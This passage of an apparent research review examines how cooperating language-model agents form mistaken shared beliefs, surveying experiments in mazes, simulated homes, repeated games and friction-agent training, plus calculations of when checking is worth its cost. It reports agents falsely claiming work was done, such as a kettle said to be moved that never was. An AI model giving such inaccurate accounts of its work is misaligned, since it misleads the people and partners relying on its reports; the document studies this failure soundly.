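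That quarter is generous in one respect, since it attributes the whole difference to grounding errors and counts messages that were merely long-winded. It also ignores differences between the tasks. On the other hand, some misunderstandings between partners were probably classified as failures to verify, a category that includes losing track of the shared state of the task. Nobody has gone through the transcripts to identify the cases in which an agent wrongly thought something was settled.

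In 200 further conversations, Hernandez and Wilson added instructions against all six types of error, including one to confirm shared understanding before continuing. The success rate rose to 70.5 percent. The agents received all the instructions together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the confirmation instruction.

The causes of failures in programming are also hard to identify. Khatua and colleagues' coding agents misjudged their partners' work and broke promises to them. Either can produce conflicting code, so we can't tell from the code alone how often mistaken common ground was the cause.

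### Talking about things neither agent has seen

Conversation can also give agents new false beliefs. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) placed two agents in simulated homes, one controlling a four-legged robot and the other a humanoid. They started in different rooms, and each knew only what it had seen. Only the humanoid could clean, fill or pour things, or switch them on or off.

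Some pairs couldn't talk. Others could send a message instead of acting, and others could attach messages to their actions at no cost. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, talking made the agents much less likely to choose the same action on the same object, but also less likely to finish the task:

| | Finished the task | Chose identical actions | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talking | 70.6% | 94.1% | 0 |
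| Messages cost a turn | 52.9% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Messages are free | 41.2% | 22.4% | 13.4 |

When sending a message used up a turn, the success rates of two other models also fell, by 37 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 5 for Mistral Large. All three models are now old. The success rates in the table correspond to 36, 27 and 21 tasks out of 51, and they can't all come from the 80 tasks the researchers report as their sample, so the comparison may cover fewer tasks than it appears to.

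Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute the losses to agents talking about things that neither had seen. When sending a message used up a turn, such things made up 66 percent of the objects and places that agents mentioned by their exact names in the simulation. The agents had invented some of them and merely expected to find others.

The researchers measure the effect by comparing the overlap in what the two agents have seen with the overlap in what they believe exists. They assume that an agent believes a thing exists if it has seen it or its partner has mentioned it. Suppose that each agent has seen 10 things, 8 of them the same. Together they have seen 12 different things, so the overlap is 8 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.67. If the robot mentions 4 things that neither has seen, the humanoid believes that 14 things exist, while the robot still believes that 10 do. They still have 8 in common, but the total is now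 16, so the overlap falls to 8 ÷ 16 = 0.50. If the robot had instead mentioned the 2 things that only it had seen, the overlap would have risen to 10 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.83.

The real results are close to this example. When sending a message used up a turn, the agents had seen much the same things (an overlap of 0.67), but their beliefs overlapped by only 0.51. If the agents had not mentioned unseen things, talking would have raised the overlap in beliefs by 0.19.

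The size and even the direction of this effect depend on an assumption about the speaker. When an agent mentions something unseen, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür count it among the listener's beliefs but not the speaker's. If the robot believed in the 4 things it had mentioned, the agents would have 12 beliefs in common out of 16, and talking would have raised the overlap to 0.75. They would then share a false belief rather than hold different beliefs. Mentioning something unseen can also be sensible when the instructions say that it is in the house. In the researchers' example of a helpful conversation, half of the objects and places in one message were unseen by both agents.

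The researchers also conclude that agents tended to mention what their partner had already seen instead of what it lacked. However, their measure counts every mention of something nobody had seen as a failure to inform. When sending a message used up a turn, agents made 169 mentions of things they had seen, and 59 of these (35 percent) were new to the partner. The published figures imply that only about 20 percent of everything the agents had seen was new to the partner. By this comparison, the agents did favour what their partner lacked, and their main fault was mentioning so many things nobody had seen.

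Silent pairs may also have done better because they nearly always chose the same action. This was wasteful, but if one agent failed, the other was attempting the same thing. When agents divide the work, each part depends on one of them doing it. If one agent wrongly believes its partner has done its part, that part stays undone.

### How a kettle was moved without anyone moving it

In one task with free messages, the agents had to bring an electric kettle, a lamp and a backpack to the entrance hall, one after another, and then put all three on a chair in the dining room. A silent pair completed 83 percent of the task. The talking pair completed none of it, after errors that built up in four steps:

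1. At the very start, the robot reported that it had moved the kettle, which was false. The humanoid correctly reported at the same moment that it couldn't find the kettle.
2. The humanoid then confirmed that the kettle had been moved. When the robot admitted that it was still looking for it, the humanoid "corrected" the robot, and the robot agreed that this part was complete.
3. Neither could find the lamp, so they agreed to skip it, and later the backpack as well.
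4. The robot announced that the kettle was in the entrance hall. The humanoid reported fetching it and putting it on the chair.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür say the simulation never contained a kettle, which is hard to reconcile with how much of the task the silent pair completed. The agents' reports were false whether or not there was a kettle.

By the end of the second step, both agents said they believed the kettle had moved, and each could see that the other said so too. Clark's conditions for common ground require a shared basis, but the agents had only their conversation. The humanoid had relied on the robot's report, and the robot dropped its correct doubt because the humanoid had confirmed that report. Each was mistaken about its partner, because it treated the other's word as independent evidence when neither had checked the kettle.

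### Does joint work get worse over time?

Van der Meulen and colleagues' card players played well together at first and then got worse. Most of the research on language models measures only how well a pair did by the end, so it can't distinguish a pair that got worse from one that never worked well.

Hernandez and Wilson found that 37 percent of conversations still running at turn 12 eventually succeeded, compared with 19 percent of those still running at turn 20. They suggest that misunderstandings compound. But conversations ended early only if they succeeded, so the harder ones remained.

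An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 60 out of 100 pairs have a constant 10 percent chance of succeeding in each turn, and the other 40 have no chance at all. About 57 pairs will succeed within 30 turns. Of the pairs still running after 12 turns, 25 percent will succeed by turn 30, but of those still running after 20 turns, only 10 percent will, even though no pair has become less likely to succeed in a given turn.

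The simulated homes provide better evidence of decline, but in how closely the agents' beliefs matched rather than in their performance. When sending a message used up a turn, conversation at first brought the agents' beliefs closer together than exploration alone. This benefit then shrank, and by the end it had become a loss of 0.15. Part of this decline comes from the method, because the researchers never remove anything from an agent's beliefs. An invented lamp stays there even if the agent has searched every room and reported that there is no lamp. Still, the exchange about the kettle shows that agents can keep building on an early falsehood.

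Timing also mattered in relay inference, where o3 could rescue less the later it joined. This may be because an early arrangement became harder to change or because early mistakes couldn't be undone. The result doesn't show that the two weak models ever worked well together and then stopped.

### When a longer memory does the damage

Cooperation can also decay because agents pay too much attention to the past. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They varied how many previous rounds the players could see, from none to 80.

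In 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game, players cooperated at least 95 percent of the time whatever the length of the record. Liu and colleagues say that cooperation decayed in the other 18, though the size of the drop varied enormously. These are some of the rates of cooperation:

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 92.1% | 36.2% | 16.7% | 20.6% |
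| GPT-OSS-120B, Public Goods Game | 75.4% | 50.4% | 13.1% | 4.0% |
| Mistral-7B, Trust Game | 37.8% | 40.2% | 37.6% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Public Goods Game | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The researchers' explanation is that one defection provokes another, and a player with a long record keeps seeing both for many rounds. To test whether the record's content matters or only its length, they showed players of the Trust Game 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. In effect, a false picture of their shared past led the players to cooperate more.

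Liu and colleagues also paired players that could see a record of two rounds with players that could see 80. The players with the longer record generally cooperated less. For Llama-4-Scout in the Trust Game, the difference was 28 percentage points. This is the opposite of the card game, where the agent that stops watching its partner is at fault.

The players' written reasoning suggests a loss of hope more than growing suspicion. With longer records, they used words about betrayal and risk about as often, but used words about trust and cooperation less often, with a drop of 57 percent in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then trained Mistral-7B on reasoning about long-term benefits in the Public Goods Game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate in the Trust Game rose from 34.8 to 100 percent. But 98 percent of the training examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have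 learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

This kind of decay is closer to defection than to mistaken common ground. The card players share one score, but these players could gain by exploiting each other, and their view of the partner may even have been accurate, if the partner really had defected. Someone who saw only the results could confuse the two problems, since the agents end up serving themselves in both. They need different remedies, however. Hiding old rounds should help players that keep retaliating for past defections, but it would not help a pair that had misunderstood each other's strategy, and it might remove the evidence of the misunderstanding.

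Like the other researchers, Liu and colleagues mostly report one average per game. Their figures show that cooperation is lower with longer records, but do not show that it falls as a game goes on.

### Agents that stop paying attention

In the simulation, an agent learns to play well with its partner, stops modelling that partner too early, and keeps playing as their strategies diverge. None of the experiments with language models isolates this sequence. The agents in the mazes, puzzles and simulated homes had never worked with their partner, so they had no good arrangement to lose. The players in the repeated games had time to establish one, but the researchers gave them the record of play in every round and didn't test whether they had stopped using it to predict their partner.

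Language models also have no obvious equivalent of locking. A card player locks when it freezes a few numbers, which an experimenter can look up. The maze agents received the whole conversation again at every turn. They could still ignore what their partner had just said, but an experimenter would have to infer that from their behaviour, for example by changing the partner's strategy without warning and watching whether the agents responded.

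The closest thing to locking occurred in the simulated homes. In several tasks, one agent reported that a stage was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped planning with the work unfinished. Silent pairs given the same tasks finished the remaining parts. The talking agents stopped because they falsely believed they had settled the matter between them. But that belief was about the housework, and Dongre and Hakkani-Tür don't report whether either agent had understood its partner any better beforehand.

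## How can the mistake be detected and repaired, and when is checking worth its cost?

An agent with mistaken common ground sees no reason to look for its mistake, so either a supervisor has to check for it or the agent has to check at set times. But checking takes time and messages, and an agent that checked constantly would lose the main benefit of common ground.

### Comparing what the partners believe

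A supervisor could ask each of the two list-checkers two questions:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| How are you splitting the list? | By surname | By first name |
| How does your partner think you are splitting it? | By surname | By first name |

Each agent's answers are internally consistent, so neither would find anything wrong by examining its own beliefs. The mistake appears only when the supervisor compares the two agents' answers.

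*Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky, 2026) makes this comparison for the Map Task conversations. For each mention of a landmark, it records which one the speaker meant, which one the listener understood, and what each believed about the other's interpretation. If the landmarks differ, a person who has noticed can raise the problem, but neither will if both think the landmarks match.

In the test conversations, this method found 45 of 69 misunderstandings, or 65 percent. Without the beliefs about beliefs, it found only 26 percent, all through a rule about landmarks that appear twice on one map. The drop probably overstates how much those beliefs help with detection. In every kind of misunderstanding the researchers distinguish, the two people mean different landmarks, so comparing the landmarks should be enough to detect the misunderstanding. The beliefs about beliefs add information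 about whether either person has noticed it, and therefore whether an outsider needs to step in.

GPT-5 inferred these beliefs from the conversation and the maps, and it could use later remarks to interpret earlier ones. An agent in the middle of a job can't see its partner's map or what will be said later.

### Comparing beliefs with the facts

Two partners can also agree on something false, like the GPT-4o agents that declared their grids identical. To catch this, an observer needs a record of the facts. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used six recorded conversations between a searcher in a building and a remote director with a flawed map. Annotators watched video from the searcher's head camera and, after every utterance, wrote down what each person believed, wanted and had committed to. Three language models and another pair of annotators did the same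 from the transcript alone.

A language model acting as judge then compared the transcript-based records with the video-based ones and sorted the discrepancies into four types:

- *Belief contradiction:* the searcher and the director believe opposite things, for example about which room the green box is in.
- *Omission:* the record lacks a belief that it should contain.
- *Unsupported belief:* nothing confirms or contradicts a belief in the record.
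- *False belief:* a belief in the record conflicts with the facts.

Only a belief contradiction is itself a difference between partners. The judge reported about 3,400 discrepancies in Claude Sonnet 4's records, or three per utterance, and about 1,600 in the human annotators' records. Most of these are errors by the model or annotator reading the transcript, not misunderstandings between the searcher and the director. A monitor that raised an alarm for every discrepancy would constantly interrupt the team.

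The judge was also unreliable. When the researchers checked its findings for one conversation, the share of reported discrepancies that were real ranged from 88 percent when o3-mini judged its own records to 52 percent when Claude judged the human ones. These figures don't include discrepancies the judge missed. Each model also judged its own records, so it could easily have overlooked the same thing twice.

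Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *Are you with me?*, applied the four types to 20 pairs of people who had to find and photograph objects in a video game. An automated system found 1,447 discrepancies, mostly omissions. A pair's average number of discrepancies over the first three levels predicted its number in the fourth fairly well (a correlation of 0.56), but the researchers warn that some pairs may simply have had more discrepancies throughout. They compared performance for only two pairs, too few to show that the count predicts failure. The pair with fewer discrepancies scored 8 points out of 19, and the other scored 5.

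### Asking the agents themselves

An experimenter who works with AI agents can stop them after every action and ask what they think. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CollabSim*, did this with four language models in four tasks. They asked each agent how it saw the situation, what it thought the others were trying to do, and what it planned to do itself, with slight changes of wording between tasks. A program then scored how similar the agents' answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical answers:

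| Task | The situation | Partners' intentions | Own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investing privately or in a shared fund | 0.893 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Choosing a candidate from scattered facts | 0.912 | 0.856 | 0.889 |
| Trading shapes to fill orders | 0.881 | 0.855 | 0.868 |
| Describing and drawing a route | 0.840 | 0.787 | 0.764 |

In three of the four tasks, the answers differed most on partners' intentions. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents have particular trouble agreeing about what their partners intend.

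But the score compares the agents' answers to the same question, which is the wrong comparison for finding mistaken strategic common ground. In the route task, the guide should say that its partner is trying to draw a route, and the follower should say that its partner is trying to describe one. These answers differ even though both are right. Researchers could instead compare what the guide says about the follower's plan with what the follower says about its own, since the probes already collect both answers.

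The agents' confidence did not reliably show whether they understood each other. Two Llama-4 agents reported an average confidence of 0.95 on the route task but scored 0.05 for accuracy. A pair of GPT-5.5 agents had a confidence of 0.93 and an accuracy of 0.52. When the guide in that pair could see the follower's drawing, accuracy rose to 0.98, but confidence only to 0.94. Seeing the drawing evidently revealed mistakes that the conversation had not, because 36 percent of the follower's drawing actions were now corrections, up from none.

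Seeing the drawing improved accuracy in six of the eight combinations of model and prompt, but the individual figures are weak evidence. In the task where three agents choose a candidate, every accuracy is a multiple of one third, which is what we would expect if only one group had played each version.

Agents can have real common ground and still agree on a poor plan. In the investment task, agents told one another that they would invest privately, understood this, and so missed the higher returns from the shared fund.

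Similarly, a steady score is weak evidence, because a badly matched pair of locked agents can also have one. In the card game, a pair might average 85 for thousands of games without any sign that 88 was possible. To find out, it would have to try something different or know what well-coordinated pairs usually score.

### Questions that slow a team down

One way to expose a mistake is to add an agent that asks awkward questions, so that the team slows down and examines its assumptions. Researchers call this *friction*. *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tests friction on a logic puzzle with four cards showing A, 4, D and 7. Players decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, but people often choose the 4.

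In their example, the friction agent asks whether turning over the 4 would reveal anything about vowels. The team realises that it wouldn't, because the rule doesn't say what must be behind an even number. The agent then asks why the 7 is relevant, although the 7 is a correct choice. A team member explains that a vowel behind it would break the rule, and the team keeps it. Questions like these are useful even if the questioner doesn't know which belief is wrong, as long as the team defends its correct beliefs. The Grok 3 agent that gave up an accurate map reading when its partner objected might well have given up the 7 too.

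The researchers trained the friction agent in six ways and had copies of GPT-4o play the team. The method designed for friction did best on the puzzle, scoring 0.485 on the coarser of two accuracy measures, against 0.418 for the next best. In a task about the weights of blocks, it also produced more common ground than any other method when the prompt had team members modify the agent's suggestions (8.3 items, against 5.8 for the next best). Under ordinary conditions, however, it produced 5.1 items, fewer than two of the other methods did.

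All these teams had a friction agent, so the comparison shows which training worked best, but not whether having such an agent helps a team.

Zhu and colleagues trained the participants themselves to ask. Their model, Qwen3.5-27B, had to decide at 278 points in the Map Task conversations whether to answer normally or to query something. A question was warranted in 120 cases. The researchers used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and unnecessary questions:

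| Version of the model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary preference training | 0.344 |
| Untrained, with a summary of what it could know about the beliefs | 0.410 |
| Two kinds of friction training, with the same summary | 0.416 and 0.417 |
| Untrained, with worked examples in the prompt | 0.490 to 0.510 |
| A third kind of friction training, which made it ask every time | 0.603 |

Friction training barely improved on the untrained model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it mainly preserved an ability the model already had, which ordinary training could damage. The model with the highest F1 score asked every time, so it had learned nothing about when to ask. It asked 158 unnecessary questions but missed no misunderstandings, whereas never asking would have missed 120. Asking every time is therefore better than never asking if a missed misunderstanding does more than about 1.3 times as much harm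 as an unnecessary question (158 ÷ 120). We can't judge this from F1, because it doesn't account for how much harm each error does.

Telling agents to maintain their common ground isn't a reliable substitute either. Chen and colleagues instructed some agents to track their teammates' understanding and confirm that they had been understood. With Claude 4.6 Sonnet, this raised cooperation in the three-agent investment game from 0 to 83 percent. But when messages were limited to 15 words, the same instructions lowered the accuracy of both Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.5 in choosing a candidate from 100 to 0 percent. Some agents had treated the advice as a reason to be polite and agreed before sharing what they knew.

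### Who should change course?

Van der Meulen and colleagues propose that agents can repair mistaken common ground by modelling each other again or by talking about their strategy. They tested neither remedy, and their simulated card players couldn't talk. Both remedies also depend on something prompting a locked agent to act.

Resuming modelling can fail if both agents overcorrect at once, as the two learners in the eagerness model did. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that copies of a language model easily get stuck like this. In one task, two agents had ten steps to collect eight balls. They chose simultaneously and couldn't communicate, and if both chose the same ball, neither got it.

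Calling one agent the leader and the other the follower didn't help on its own. When the model always gave its most probable answer, no pair finished. Both agents chose the same ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again.

Randomness helps only a little. If two agents choose independently with the same probabilities, the chance that they pick different balls is at most 7/8 when eight remain, 5/6 when six remain, and so on. The chance of finishing in the minimum of four steps is therefore at most

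7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 27 percent.

Asking each agent to predict its partner's choice raised the success rate in this kind of task to 73 percent. But the predictions were right only about 30 percent of the time when the agents needed to choose different targets, and over 90 percent of the time when they needed to choose the same one. An agent that predicts a copy of itself tends to predict its own first choice. If it then avoids that choice, the copy does too, so the prediction is wrong.

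Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to prompt each agent to work out what the task requires and then use its role to find its own share. For example, both agents might put the balls in the same order, with the leader taking the first and the follower the second. This raised the success rate from 71.1 to 99.6 percent across tasks that required agents to separate, to converge, or to do both. The agents did about as well when they couldn't see their partner's past actions, so they hardly needed to model each other.

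They still depended on common ground, because each assumed that its partner would derive the same division of labour. The researchers acknowledge that agents that reason differently might not, although they can reach the same division through repeated attempts. If one agent ordered the balls by colour and the other by distance, they would be in the same position as the list-checkers.

Agents that discover a mistaken plan also need to know which of them should change. If both list-checkers realised their mistake and each adopted the other's rule, their rules would still differ. A convention that the second agent adopts the first agent's rule would prevent this, provided both knew which agent was first.

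### When a message is worth sending

*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) describes these problems in teams of simulated helicopter pilots. In early versions, a commander finished fighting and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battlefield. In another case, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report. Adding a special instruction for each failure didn't help for long, because new failures kept appearing.

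Tambe therefore gave the pilots general rules for teamwork in a system called STEAM. Before starting a joint task, the leader asks for a commitment and repeats the request until everyone confirms. An earlier version had no explicit procedure for this, and pilots sometimes wrongly assumed that the others were committed to the task. If team members disagree about what to do, the leader's choice stands. A pilot that discovers that the task is complete, impossible or no longer relevant has to make sure that the whole team believes this too before it stops. Under this rule, the commander would have had to tell the others before flying home.

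Sending a message at every such point would be expensive, so a STEAM pilot sends one only if

chance that the others don't already know × cost of the resulting confusion > cost of the message.

In clear weather, pilots don't announce each route point they reach, because the others can probably see it and little would go wrong if they couldn't. They do report enemy tanks, even though the others have probably seen them, because the consequences of being wrong are serious. In poor visibility, they start announcing the route points too.

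A team that always communicated sent 10 to 20 times as many messages to do the same job. A team that rarely communicated got stuck on the way to the battlefield. On a different mission, it managed with one or two messages as long as everything went as expected, but not when Tambe made some helicopters arrive late.

STEAM can still make the mistake it is meant to prevent. It estimates what the others know by assuming that teammates in the same place can see the same things. This is projection, like the Miami captain's assumption that the controller knew about the storms. If the assumption is wrong, the pilot overestimates the chance that the others know and stays silent.

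The system can recover when a pilot wrongly believes that the team has committed to a task and starts alone. If the pilot then receives a message asking for that commitment, it stops and goes through the commitment procedure with the others. But if every pilot believed that the team had already committed, none of them would send that message.

### What a check is worth

Tambe used only rough values such as "low" and "high", but we can calculate the value of a check using the earlier payoff table. Acting yields 1 if the partner joins in and −3 if it doesn't, while holding back yields 0. Acting is therefore worthwhile only if the probability *q* that the partner joins in is at least 0.75.

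Suppose a check reveals for certain whether the partner will join in. The agent can then act when it will and hold back when it won't, for an average of *q*. Without the check, the best it can do is the larger of 0 and 4*q* − 3:

| Chance that the partner joins in | Best result without a check | Result with a check | Value if the agent knows the odds | Value if it would act regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
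| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

An agent that knows the odds gains most from a check at the threshold, where it is least sure what to do. An agent with mistaken common ground would act regardless, so when *q* is 0.60 the check is worth twice as much to it, because it prevents a loss the better-informed agent would have avoided anyway. But the mistaken agent thinks *q* is 1, so it calculates that the check is worth nothing. An agent therefore can't safely rely on its own confidence to decide whether to check.

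Most checks are less reliable than this. Suppose that *q* is 0.6 and that the agent asks, "Are we agreed?" A partner that shares the plan always says yes, but one that has misunderstood also says yes 80 percent of the time. After a yes, the chance that the partner will join in is

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 65 percent.

This is still below 75 percent, so the agent should hold back whatever the answer is, which makes the question worthless. Suppose it instead asks a question that a mistaken partner would answer correctly only 10 percent of the time, such as who is checking Nora Adams. A correct answer then raises the chance to about 94 percent, so the agent can act, and the question is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.48. Fluent agreement is weak evidence because a partner that has misunderstood is nearly as likely to give it as one that has understood.

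### When to stop checking and when to start again

Suppose a reliable check reduces an agent's payoff by 0.5. If the agent is about to act once, the check is worth 3(1 − *q*), so the agent should skip it if *q* is above about 83 percent. But an agent that locks will rely on the same belief many times. If it expects to act for 20 rounds without looking at its partner, and the partner either shares the plan throughout or not at all, checking first is worth 20 × 3(1 − *q*), so the agent should skip the check only if *q* is above about 99.2 percent.

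The longer an agent plans to go without checking, therefore, the surer it should be before it stops. The partner in the earlier example changes its play noticeably in one game out of 20 while it is still learning. An agent needs to see 58 consecutive games without such a change to be 95 percent sure that this partner has settled, but about 94 to be 99.2 percent sure.

Even an arrangement that both partners understood correctly can stop working later. Suppose it gives the agent a payoff of 1 per round while it works, but has a 1 percent chance of breaking down unnoticed in each round. After a breakdown, the agent gets −3 per round until its next check, which restores the arrangement. Each check again reduces its payoff by 0.5.

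| Rounds between checks | Average result per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.58 |
| 100 | −0.49 |

An agent that checks in every round spends half of what it earns on checking. One that checks every 100 rounds loses far more to breakdowns than it saves. The best interval balances the cost of checks against the cost of breakdowns, which last for about half an interval on average. As long as breakdowns are rare, it is roughly

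√(2 × cost of a check ÷ (chance of a breakdown × loss per round)).

Here this gives √(1 ÷ 0.04) = 5 rounds, because a breakdown turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 3. If breakdowns were four times as likely, the agent should check twice as often.

This partly supports van der Meulen and colleagues' claim that common ground is valuable because it spares agents the effort of modelling each other. With these numbers, an agent should ignore its partner most of the time. If the partner and the task could never change, it should never recheck once it was sure. If either can change, it should treat common ground as settled only until the next check, but the simulated card players never check again.

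An agent can also reduce the effort of checking by relying on fewer conventions, as in off-belief learning, or by establishing the notation in its first message, as o3 did in relay inference.

A fixed schedule is wasteful if the risk changes, so some events should trigger a check at once:

- *The partner changes.* Another agent may have taken over, as the second control centre did on the Miami flight, or the partner may have received new instructions.
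- *The task changes.* A plan that suited the old task may not suit the new one.
- *The stakes rise.* A check that wasn't worthwhile before an easily corrected step may be essential before deleting a file.
- *The partner does something unexpected.* Suppose the agent is 95 percent sure of its common ground and sees an action that would be ten times as likely without it. Its confidence should fall to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × 10) ≈ 66 percent, so it should stop acting and ask.

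An agent needs some doubt about its common ground to respond to a surprise. If it is certain, the same calculation leaves its confidence at 100 percent whatever its partner does. The agent can stop adjusting its strategy, but it should keep a rough expectation of its partner's behaviour and notice when the partner departs from that expectation.

The list-checkers would see no such surprise, because neither was watching the other's work, so they would need a scheduled check. A supervisor could pick just ten of the ten thousand names at random and ask both agents who was responsible for each. If surnames and first names are each spread evenly over the two halves of the alphabet, independently of each other, the two ways of splitting the list disagree about who is responsible for half of the names. The chance of missing the mistake would then be 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.
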